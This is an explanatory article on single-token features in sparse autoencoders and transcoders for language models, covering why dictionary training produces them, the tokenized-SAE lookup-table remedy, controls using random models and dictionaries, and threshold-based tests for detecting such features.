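# Single-token features in sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and how they affect circuit explanations

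## What a single-token feature is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to break that activity into parts a person can recognise. A transcoder is similar but has a different training target. The parts are called features (or "latents" in some papers), and a typical feature responds to something like Arabic script or DNA sequences. A single-token feature responds only to one word, such as "red", wherever it occurs. Single-token features appear in circuits, the step-by-step explanations of model behaviour that researchers build from features, and their role there is often unclear.

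### From tokens to logits

A language model processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Each token is a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. Many vocabularies include the leading space in a word's token, so "red", " red" and " Red" can be three separate tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes a linear projection of this sum as its input and adds its output to the sum.

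A layer has two parts. Attention heads move information from the residual stream of one position to that of another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and applies a nonlinear function to what it finds there. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps roughly as follows, for layer $l$ and position $t$:

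$$x^{\text{mid}}_{l,t} = x_{l,t} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_{l,h}(x_{l,1:t})$$

$$x_{l+1,t} = x^{\text{mid}}_{l,t} + \text{MLP}_l(x^{\text{mid}}_{l,t})$$

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final state into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A logit is a token's score as a candidate for the next token, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

Since every layer only adds to the residual stream, the current token's embedding also has a direct path to the unembedding that bypasses every layer. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with only this path. Such a model can at best learn bigram statistics, that is, which token tends to follow which. Larger models keep the path, and it seems to help with pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". So part of what a model predicts from a single token needs no MLP, which matters when a token feature appears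 in an explanation of what the MLPs do.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The obvious units for explaining an MLP would be its neurons, but most neurons respond to a jumble. In the one-layer model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took apart, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their suggested cause is superposition: the model represents more features than it has neurons and gives each feature its own combination of neurons. An SAE is an attempt to recover those combinations. It takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model, encodes it, and rebuilds it:

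$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $z$ holds one activation value per feature. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so that a feature is either silent or active to some degree. The whole set of features is the dictionary, and it is usually much larger than the vector it describes: Bricken and colleagues went up to 131,072 features for an MLP layer of 512 neurons. Training minimises

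$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the rate of exchange between them. The average number of features active at a token position is the L0. Later dictionaries often swap the activation function. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values and so fixes the L0 in advance; JumpReLU sets to zero whatever falls below a threshold.

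Each feature therefore has two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines which activations switch it on. Its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, determines what it adds to the output when it is on. Much earlier work identified a feature with its decoder vector alone. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat it as the pair, arguing that reading and writing are distinct operations and that either vector can carry a signal without the other. Much of what follows depends on this point.

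A transcoder has the same form. Its input is the input of an MLP layer, and its target is that layer's output:

$$L_{\text{TC}} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - (W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

A transcoder's loss differs from an SAE's only in the reconstruction term, but this changes what a feature means. An SAE describes what a layer contains, while a transcoder imitates what an MLP layer does. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) criticise SAEs for compressing activations without modelling the component's behaviour. Their skip transcoder adds a linear term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ alongside the features, so the features don't have to model the linear part of the MLP.

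Suppose an SAE and a transcoder each have a feature for "red". In an SAE on the residual stream, the feature means that the activation has a "red" component, which is unsurprising because the embedding of "red" is one of the vectors summed to produce the activation. In a transcoder, the feature means that the MLP layer outputs roughly a particular vector when given "red". This suggests that transcoders should have fewer pure token features, and there is a little evidence that they do. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on MLP inputs, both at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which dictionary each feature came from. They judged 16 of the SAE features and 6 of the transcoder features to be "context-free", meaning that the feature appeared to fire on one token with no visible influence from context. However, they judged the features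 by eye, and the samples were small.

Transcoders come in two layouts. The features of a per-layer transcoder write only to the output of their own MLP layer. The features of a cross-layer transcoder may also write to all later layers, so the reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s output adds up contributions from every layer up to that point:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

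*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built its method on cross-layer transcoders. Per-layer transcoders are still used for the same purpose. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each for the Qwen-3 models.

Researchers use these dictionaries to find circuits, the parts of a model's computation that produce specific behaviours. A circuit is then described as features and the connections between them. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". Their attribution graph shows how much tokens and features contribute to later features and to the output for that prompt. In the graph, features for the word "Digital" promote features for saying "D" in the right place. These promote a feature labelled "say DAG", which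 raises the logit of the answer. Similar paths start at "Analytics" and "Group". The circuit thus starts with features that respond to particular words and ends with a feature that promotes a particular token.

### Token, token in context, output token

A single-token feature is a feature that activates mainly on one input token and its close variants, such as capitalised or inflected forms. This definition follows *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which compares such features to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one person. A single-token feature can still activate weakly on other tokens, and numerical thresholds are needed to specify how much.

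How common these features seem depends heavily on the thresholds. With fairly strict ones, Cho and colleagues count 364 single-token features out of nearly 295,000 across all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, and 91% of the 364 are in layer 0, the earliest. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which covers 3.5 million features in five models, also finds them concentrated in layer 0. The share in the middle of Pythia-410M, 16 out of 50, is much higher. The models and dictionaries differ, but the test is also looser when a human reader checks whether a feature's strongest examples all show the same word.

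Two other kinds of feature are easily mistaken for single-token features. A token-in-context feature fires on one token, but only in certain contexts. An output-token feature raises the model's prediction of one token, whatever input made the feature fire. Below are invented activation values for one feature of each of the three kinds, all related to "the", on a sentence that begins in everyday English and ends in mathematics.

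| Token | Single-token feature: "the" | Token-in-context feature: "the" in mathematical text | Output-token feature: "the" comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| student | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |
| the | 8.2 | 0 | 0 |
| room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| and | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| proved | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| the | 8.0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| theorem | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single-token feature is active on every "the", including the capitalised one, at about the same strength. The token-in-context feature is active on "the" only in a mathematical context, so it is inactive on "left the room". The output-token feature is active on the verbs in this sentence, where "the" is a likely next token, and never on "the" itself. Someone who saw only the last two rows could not tell the single-token feature from the token-in-context feature.

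Real features are less clear-cut than these. An early example of a token-in-context feature, which Bricken and colleagues found in a dictionary of 512 features, activates most strongly on "the" in mathematical text. It also activates on words such as "special" and "this" when a noun phrase follows them, and it raises the predicted probability of mathematical words like "denominator". The feature can be described by its input (the word "the" in mathematics) or by its action (predicting a mathematical noun phrase), but the action better explains why it also activates on words other than "the".

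Larger dictionaries contain more specific features. One dictionary trained by Bricken and colleagues has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in different contexts, and the one for machine-learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier". A model could instead represent "the" once, represent the subject matter once, and combine the two. Bricken and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the combined features. The sparsity penalty may favour one combined feature over two separate ones, in which case the combination comes from how the dictionary was trained. Or the model itself may benefit from the combination. With "the" and "physics" as separate features, the logits can only be the sum of "words that follow *the*" and "words that occur in physics", while a dedicated feature for "the" in physics allows a sharper prediction. They lean towards the view that this benefit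 to the model explains at least some of the combined features.

Single-token features can also be confused with output-token features. The usual way to identify an output-token feature is to multiply its decoder vector by the unembedding and find the top-scoring token, but single-token features tend to pass that test too. Cho and colleagues found that for 89% of them the top output token was the token they fire on, compared with 12% for other features. A feature whose top output token is "red" may therefore respond to "red" or predict it. Checking the encoder vector or where the feature is active distinguishes the two.

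In some models, a feature's depth gives a rough first guess at whether it aligns with input or output tokens. Liu and Deng compared encoder vectors with the embeddings and decoder vectors with the unembedding in Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the share of features that align with a coherent cluster of tokens on each side. A cluster can be a family of related words, so this class is broader than single-token features. On the input side, the share is very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model. On the output side, it starts near zero and passes 50% at the final layer. In the Gemma-2 models, which use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, the two shares are nearly equal at every depth, high at both ends and lower in the middle, so depth doesn't indicate which side a feature aligns with.

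### What a token feature in a circuit may be

A circuit may contain a feature labelled "red", with an arrow coming in from the word "red" in the prompt and another going out to a later feature. The feature may represent a real processing step, in which the MLP does something with "red" that later layers depend on. It may only restate the input, since the embedding of "red" is already in the residual stream, where later layers can read it. Or it may be an artefact of how the dictionary was trained, with no counterpart in the model. The diagram looks the same in all three cases, but the feature should be treated differently in each. If it represents a real step, it belongs in the explanation. If it only restates the input, we can delete it and draw the arrow directly from the word to the later feature. If it is an artefact, it may not appear in the next dictionary, and the part of the explanation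 that relies on it may no longer hold.

Researchers have long worried that single-token features only restate the token. Bricken and colleagues listed them among the features that "seemed like bugs", because a model could get the same effect without using the MLP, by learning different bigram statistics.

To check for artefacts, they ran a control experiment in which they shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their one-layer model, destroying whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. The dictionary still contained many single-token features, including ones for "span", "file", "nature" and the full stop, but they could make little sense of the rest. The single-token features probably appear because shuffled embeddings still give each token its own vector, which an SAE will find. A clean, easily named single-token feature is therefore not evidence that the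 model has learned anything about the token. *Tokenized SAEs* points to the training data as another source of such features, because single tokens and pairs of tokens recur far more often than any specific wider context, so the dictionary favours them.

Transcoders imitate a computation, but they have the same difficulty. Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLP layers with transcoder features and trace their circuits in the resulting "replacement model". They warn that this model may use different mechanisms from the original even where the outputs agree.

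*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes an example involving the word "red". In a pruned circuit from one TopK transcoder, several features had only that token among their strongest activations. One was nearly a copy of a single neuron in the original MLP. Two others aligned only weakly with a different neuron, and the paper interprets them as combinations of a few neurons that pick out a well-defined concept none of those neurons isolates. It calls this interpretation debatable because the two features are active at the same time and may be parts of one larger structure.

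## Why training produces single-token features, and how to get fewer of them

In *Tokenized SAEs* (2024), Thomas Dooms and Daniel Wilhelm give the most detailed explanation of single-token features and propose a change to the SAE meant to reduce them. They observe that a model's activation at a given position looks much like the activation the token there would produce without context, and that some tokens are far more common in the training text than others. An SAE that has to rebuild these activations from a few features therefore gains a lot by giving a common token its own feature.

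### The last token dominates the activation

Dooms and Wilhelm ran about 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens through several models and recorded the residual stream at the last position. They also ran single tokens through the same models, each preceded only by the beginning-of-text marker, and compared the two sets of activations by cosine similarity. The similarity was high at every layer of every model. In more than 20% of prompts, the closest match among all single-token activations came from the prompt's own last token, or from a variant that differed only in capitals or spacing. This held even for Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

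This is less surprising given that the residual stream includes the token's own embedding. A little more context improves the match, and in GPT-2 Small the last three tokens are generally enough for a good approximation at any depth.

The match is only geometric, though. The model predicts worse when it has only the last few tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm don't claim otherwise. But the reconstruction term in an SAE's loss measures only squared distance, so a feature that supplies the token's part of the activation lowers the loss whether or not later layers use that part.

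### Frequent tokens repay a feature of their own

An activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so activations from common short token sequences are also common in the SAE's training data. The frequencies of these sequences are extremely uneven. In OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, Dooms and Wilhelm count about 2,000 short sequences that may be more than a million times as common as an arbitrary one.

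The effect on the loss can be worked out roughly. Suppose the activation $x$ has cosine similarity $c$ with the vector that its token produces alone. Leaving the bias aside, a single feature whose decoder vector points along that vector can account for a fraction $c^2$ of the squared length of $x$, which is about half when $c = 0.7$. Without this feature, several others would have to do the same work, and each would add to the sparsity penalty or take up one of the $k$ places in a TopK dictionary. If the feature saves $s$ each time the token occurs, and the token makes up a fraction $p$ of the text, the feature lowers the average loss by

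$$\Delta L = p \cdot s$$

As an invented example, if a token makes up 1 in 20 of all tokens and a feature for it lowers the training loss by 10 units each time the token appears, the feature lowers the average loss per token by 0.5 units. A feature for a subject that comes up once in 10,000 tokens and lowers the loss by 30 units each time lowers the average by 0.003 units. Because the dictionary has a limited number of features, training will favour the first.

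Measurements on RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, fit this account. At layers 5, 8 and 11, the reconstruction error for a token presented alone is lower for tokens that are more frequent in OpenWebText, and frequent tokens activate fewer features. The error falls less steeply with frequency for pairs of tokens. Rarer tokens tend to share a feature with others of similar meaning.

These are correlations, but a synthetic experiment isolates the effect of frequency. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200, and checked how many of the 3,200 an SAE with the same number of features found. When all directions were equally frequent, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. When the frequencies ranged over more than four orders of magnitude, it found 43%,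 almost all of them the most frequent ones. Three other SAE designs found only 7–9% when frequencies were uneven, but they found almost none when frequencies were equal, so frequency can't be their only problem.

Cho and colleagues found that single-token features respond mostly to moderately frequent tokens, not the most frequent ones. Tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency accounted for 66.5% of these features, about 2.5 times the comparison share of 26.7%. The study rejected the hypotheses that the features are spread evenly over frequency bands or in proportion to token frequency. Over half of the features responded to content nouns and fewer than 5% to function words.

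These findings may be compatible if the most frequent tokens get more than one feature each. A large dictionary can split "the" into many token-in-context features, as happened in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, and none of these would count as a single-token feature. Rare tokens share features, which don't count either. Tokens of intermediate frequency would then get exactly one feature each. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

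### How much of a dictionary is affected

Dooms and Wilhelm report that 76% of the RES-JB features for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small activate on at least one token presented alone. For 39% of these features, the token with the strongest activation was the same alone and in longer text, and for 66% at least one token matched. The remaining 24% of the dictionary didn't respond to lone tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest that some of those features depend on information that attention has gathered from further back in the text.

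The 76% can include features that aren't single-token features, because a feature that activates on "red" by itself may also activate on fifty other words, or much more strongly in the right context. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35–45% of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens. They also labelled the first 21 features of the layer 8 dictionary by hand and found 9 features for one token, including "Pier", "told" and "recipe", and several more for a small group of tokens. Cho and colleagues applied stricter criteria to the same family of SAEs and found only about 33 single-token features across all the layers after layer 0. The local token clearly has a strong influence on these dictionaries, but the percentage of single-token features depends on the test.

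Dictionary size also matters. In a series of layer 8 SAEs of different sizes, the smallest had no room for features that respond to one token or a few. Medium-sized ones had features that each covered several tokens, and the largest had features specific to particular tokens. A smaller dictionary is one way to get fewer single-token features, but it also leaves less room for other features. Changing the activation function seems to have little effect. Cho and colleagues compared eight SAE architectures at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found that the share of single-token features ranged from 0.92% to 0.99%.

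### A lookup table for tokens

The remedy in *Tokenized SAEs* is to supply the token's part of the activation separately, so that the features don't have to. The modified SAE has a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, and it adds the vector for the current token $t$ to the decoder's output:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

The table entry adds nothing to the sparsity penalty, and a feature that only repeats it no longer lowers the loss. The encoder is unchanged, so anyone who only wants to know which features are active can ignore the table.

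The starting values matter a good deal. Dooms and Wilhelm set each entry to a multiple of the activation that the token produces alone, and scale the encoder to match:

$$W_{\text{lookup}}(t) = \alpha\,A([\text{BOS}, t]), \qquad W_{\text{enc}} = (1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}$$

Here $A$ is the model's activation at the token's position, and BOS is the beginning-of-text marker. $\alpha$ is a guess at how much of the activation belongs to the token. A value of 0.5 worked well in all their experiments, and their estimates of $\alpha$ after training were between 0.4 and 0.6. The table also needs a higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE, up to 100 times higher, because an entry changes only when its token appears.

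Training makes the table entries better representations of their tokens. In GPT-2 Small, the learned entry closest to the activation at the end of a 128-token prompt is the one for the prompt's last token in 88–98% of cases, depending on the layer. The figure is 35–77% when the learned entries are replaced with the activations of lone tokens.

On layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, tokenized SAEs reached the same reconstruction quality as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Dooms and Wilhelm also tested three layers of the larger Pythia 1.4B, using TopK dictionaries with $k = 50$. The table below gives the relative increase in the model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, so lower is better.

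| Pythia 1.4B layer | TopK | Tokenized TopK | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

The tokenized version is better at all three layers, but its relative advantage halves between layer 12 and layer 20, perhaps because the token accounts for less of the activation later in the model. These dictionaries were trained on only 70 million tokens, which Dooms and Wilhelm consider too few, although the ordinary SAEs showed no sign of catching up.

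The gain in training speed is larger. Across the layers of GPT-2 Small, tokenized SAEs matched the final scores of ordinary SAEs 6–10 times faster, and the table added only 3–5% to the training time. Much of the speed-up probably comes from starting with a good estimate of the token vectors, which an ordinary SAE has to learn from scratch.

Fewer than 5% of the features in each tokenized dictionary activated strongly on any lone token. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated a sample of 20 features without knowing which dictionary they came from. On a scale where 1 means a feature for a single token and 5 means deep semantics, average complexity rose from 1.1 to 2.9 for a standard SAE and from 1.7 to 3.0 for a TopK one. Consistency, which measures how reliably a feature follows its apparent pattern, fell slightly for the standard SAE (3.6 to 3.4) and rose for the TopK one (3.4 to 4.2). RES-JB, which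 has no lookup table, scored 2.5 for complexity and 4.1 for consistency, so part of the improvement may reflect weak baselines. The ratings are only suggestive because the sample was so small.

### What the lookup table costs

The table triples the number of stored vectors. It has one for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 Small's vocabulary, while these SAEs have two for each of their 12,288 features. This matters less for dictionaries with many more features. A more serious problem is that tokenized SAEs tend to have more dead features, meaning features that never activate. In a longer post on *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm report that 10–50% of features are dead in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2 Small, roughly one to two times the rate for ordinary TopK SAEs. They had not tried the usual techniques for reviving dead features.

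A reader of the post pointed out that the comparison might be unfair, since a table with 50,000 entries resembles 50,000 extra features. Dooms and Wilhelm replied that a tokenized SAE with 8 features per activation dimension still reconstructed better than an ordinary SAE with 64. The ordinary SAE had roughly as many features as the tokenized one had features and table entries combined. However, the ordinary SAE had trained on only 130 million tokens and was still improving. About a quarter of its features were similar to entries in the table, so an ordinary SAE of that size partly builds such a table by itself.

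The encoder also receives the whole activation, even though the features only have to reconstruct what the table leaves over. Subtracting the token's vector before encoding could fix this, but Dooms and Wilhelm had earlier trained SAEs with the token directions removed from the encoder's input, and found that some features became harder to interpret. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge normally activates on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" in the right context, but without the token directions such features tended not to activate on those words.

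The main benefit for circuits is that each table entry has a clean label, so nobody has to work out what triggers it. A later feature that reads from the entry's direction receives information about the current token, but that information may be less specific than the label. "The" with and without a leading space have very similar entries, and if the entries for all the numerals were similar too, a feature that reads from the entry for "9" might only be detecting that the token is a number. The single-token part of the explanation remains, but the method moves it from the dictionary to the table, where it can't be mistaken for a discovery.

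Dooms and Wilhelm left transcoders outside the scope of their work, and there appear to be no published results for a tokenized transcoder since. The equation would carry over easily, with each table entry holding the MLP layer's typical output for its token and the features accounting for how context changes that output. It is unclear whether this would help as much as it does in sparse autoencoders. Token frequencies are just as uneven, but the similarity measurements were made on the residual stream, which contains the token's embedding, and an MLP's output does not have to resemble that embedding. A skip transcoder's linear term may also already capture some of what the table would, since the embedding is part of its input.

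### Single-token features in models that have learned nothing

If single-token features follow from the statistics of text, they should also appear in a model that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues found them in a one-layer model with shuffled weights, and later work has repeated the test on full-sized models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) For each model they compared the trained version with several others:

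- the model at initialisation, before any training;
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, drawn so that each weight matrix kept its mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding left in place;
- a control in which the trained weights stayed but every occurrence of a token received a fresh random embedding, so that no token had a consistent vector.

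A language model then wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per SAE and used it to judge which marked tokens in a text had activated the feature. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the random models overlapped with those for the trained model, while the control stayed near chance. Among the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones, which agrees with the clear difference Bricken and colleagues saw in their one-layer model.

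The control shows that the scoring method depends on each token having a stable vector. The control lacks these vectors, and its features are nearly impossible to explain even though its weights are fully trained. A model with random weights throughout still has a stable vector for each token, and its features are easy to explain.

Heap and colleagues also measured how concentrated each feature is on particular tokens. If $p(t)$ is the share of a feature's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$, then the entropy

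$$H = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log p(t)$$

is zero for a feature that activates on one token and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, the entropy rises from layer to layer. In the random models it tends to be lower and does not rise in the same way, so features for one or a few tokens persist all the way through. Training seems to be what replaces them with more abstract features in the later layers.

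A possible reason is that random layers preserve sparse structure. Suppose an activation is a combination $x = Dz$ of a few active elements of $z$. Multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same active elements in new directions. Token identity is the sparsest case, with exactly one element active. Heap and colleagues also found, in toy experiments, that a random MLP can make its output look sparser than its input, but they leave open which effect explains their results.

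So even in full-sized models, we should expect to find clean single-token features by default. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE that finds such features in a random network may still be describing it correctly, because the network does carry token identity forward. They conclude only that a high average score for explanations can't show that SAEs succeed on trained models. Defenders of SAEs can also point to the entropy results, which do separate trained from random models, and to earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues doubt that the chess result carries over to language, because useful concepts in a board game needn't be rare in the way that words are.

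### Dictionaries with random parts

As a control, Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They trained SAEs on trained language models but kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. The "frozen decoder" and "frozen encoder" versions keep the decoder or encoder vectors fixed, respectively. The "soft-frozen" version lets the decoder vectors move but keeps their cosine similarity with the starting values at 0.8 or above. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well a single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing the features can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

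| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explanations of the soft-frozen features were also nearly as accurate as those of the trained ones, at 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. Across all their settings, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had explanations with an accuracy above 0.7. Still, dictionaries with random components do only slightly worse on probing, and a good score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a particular feature is real.

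The soft-frozen version, which does best, is also less random than it sounds. A vector with cosine similarity 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Cho and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.67 between the decoder vectors of single-token features and the embeddings of their tokens, so a soft-frozen feature could come close to an ordinary single-token feature. But this freedom can't explain the whole result, because when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.3, probing fell just to 0.637 and editing to 0.681.

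Another objection is that features may be meaningful in groups even if individual features are not. Korznikov and colleagues answer that researchers label and manipulate features one at a time, so a dictionary that is only collectively meaningful would not serve its main purpose. They also repeated the probing test with the five best features instead of one, and the best frozen version came within 3–8% of the trained SAE. This does not settle the objection, because at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B the gap was wider with five features than with one. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

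Neither control covers transcoders, and Korznikov and colleagues don't claim that their numbers would transfer. Transcoders may also learn single-token features, since even an untrained MLP layer gives similar outputs for similar inputs. A token whose activations are similar across contexts would therefore give the transcoder a frequent, regular pattern to fit.

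## Finding single-token features from activations and from weights

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of unlabeled features, so finding the single-token ones requires an automated test. Some tests check which tokens activate a feature most strongly. Others use no text and compare the feature's encoder or decoder vector with the model's token vectors. The two approaches can differ more than a hundredfold in how many single-token features they find in the same dictionary.

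### Testing the strongest activations

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing public dictionaries, shows the texts on which each feature activates most strongly and a language model's explanation of the feature. Some single-token features are obvious there, such as feature 2575 in the layer 0 dictionary of GPT-2 Small, whose explanation is "instances of the word 'one'".

To automate the judgement, Cho and colleagues take a feature's 20 top activating tokens from Neuronpedia and make three measurements. The gap ratio compares the two highest activation values, $v_1$ and $v_2$:

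$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

It is 0 when the two values are equal and approaches 1 when the first is much larger. Lexical purity is the share of the 20 slots that the most common word occupies:

$$\text{purity} = \max_t \frac{|\{i : t_i = t\}|}{20}$$

Here $t_i$ is the token in slot $i$, lowercased and without its leading space. The code also groups inflected forms that share a stem, so "follows" and "following" count towards "follow". The complete-word rule requires the top token to begin with a word boundary, which is a leading space in GPT-2. A feature counts as a single-token feature if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6 and its top token is a complete word.

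Below is an invented top-20 list for a feature that responds to "red".

| Rank | Token | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | " red" | 9.0 |
| 2 | " Red" | 6.1 |
| 3–12 | " red", "red", " Red" and " RED", ten slots in all | 5.9 down to 4.2 |
| 13–14 | " reds", twice | 4.0, 3.8 |
| 15–20 | " crimson", " scarlet", " pink", " orange", " wine", " blood" | 3.5 down to 2.1 |

The gap is (9.0 − 6.1) / 9.0 = 0.32. Twelve of the 20 slots contain "red" in some spelling, so the purity is 0.60, or 0.70 if the plural is counted. The top token has a leading space. The feature narrowly passes all three tests.

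An ideal single-token feature can have a low gap ratio if repeats and variants of its token are counted separately. Suppose a feature activates at 8.2 and 8.0 on two occurrences of "the" and at 7.4 on "The". The two highest values give a gap of 0.02. Keeping only the strongest occurrence of each distinct token raises the gap to (8.2 − 7.4) / 8.2 = 0.10, which is still far too low. The ratio is meaningful only if we first merge all variants of a word, so that $v_2$ is the feature's highest activation on a different word.

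The formula does not include this step, and it is unclear from the published examples what the code does. Cho and colleagues report a purity of 0.87 for a "Manhattan" feature and 0.64 for a "Parks" feature, but a share of 20 slots must be a multiple of 0.05. Anyone who reuses the test should therefore decide whether a slot contains an occurrence or a distinct token, and merge the variants before calculating the gap.

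The test also seems to miss many features that a person would call single-token. It finds one among the 24,576 features at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, whereas Dooms and Wilhelm found nine by hand among the first 21. It finds two at each of layers 5 and 6, but Cho and colleagues give three examples that occur in both layers ("Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott").

### How strict the thresholds are

The table below shows how many features of GPT-2 Small pass at different thresholds. The published share is the count for all twelve layers divided by the number of features in one layer, 24,576. The next column is the same count divided by all 294,912 features. The last column is the proportion of passing features whose Neuronpedia explanation contains the top token.

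| Gap | Purity | Complete word | Features | Published share | Share of all features | Explanation contains token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0.2 | ≥ 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% | 52% |
| ≥ 0.3 | ≥ 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% | 61% |
| ≥ 0.3 | ≥ 0.6 | yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% | 64% |
| ≥ 0.4 | ≥ 0.7 | yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% | 81% |

The complete-word rule removes 91% of the features that pass the other two tests. It is meant to exclude word fragments, but a feature that responds only to the fragment "kowski" is still a single-token feature for the purposes of a circuit. The rule also excludes features whose top token is a whole word without a leading space, such as "Red" at the start of a line. Anyone looking for every single-token feature in a circuit should leave the rule out.

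Cho and colleagues describe their thresholds as conservative, but their gap ratio threshold of 0.3 is lenient. They generated random activation profiles from a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a total at random among 20 tokens, and found that the 99th percentile of the gap ratio was 0.77. They note that 0.3 is well below this, but a conservative threshold would be above 0.77, where at most 1% of random profiles could pass.

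They don't state which Dirichlet distribution they used, but the calculation is easy for the flat one, where every division of the total is equally likely. The probability that a random profile has a gap of at least $g$ is

$$P(\text{gap} \ge g) = \prod_{j=2}^{20} \frac{j}{j + c}, \qquad c = \frac{g}{1-g}$$

For $g = 0.3$ this is about 0.35, so roughly a third of random profiles pass. The 99th percentile for the flat distribution is about 0.68, which suggests that Cho and colleagues used a more uneven distribution. Even more of its profiles would presumably pass. The gap threshold alone therefore offers little protection against random profiles. Gap and purity together are much stricter and exclude 98.6% of GPT-2 Small's features, but the paper doesn't estimate how many random profiles would pass both.

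The explanations provide a partial check, since they contain the top token for 64% of the single-token features and 8% of the others. However, such explanations usually come from a language model that has seen the feature's strongest activations, so the check mostly shows that two interpretations of the same evidence agree. The share for single-token features rises to 81% at the strictest setting, which suggests that some of the 364 features respond to more than one word. The strictest setting is better for finding a small set of clean examples.

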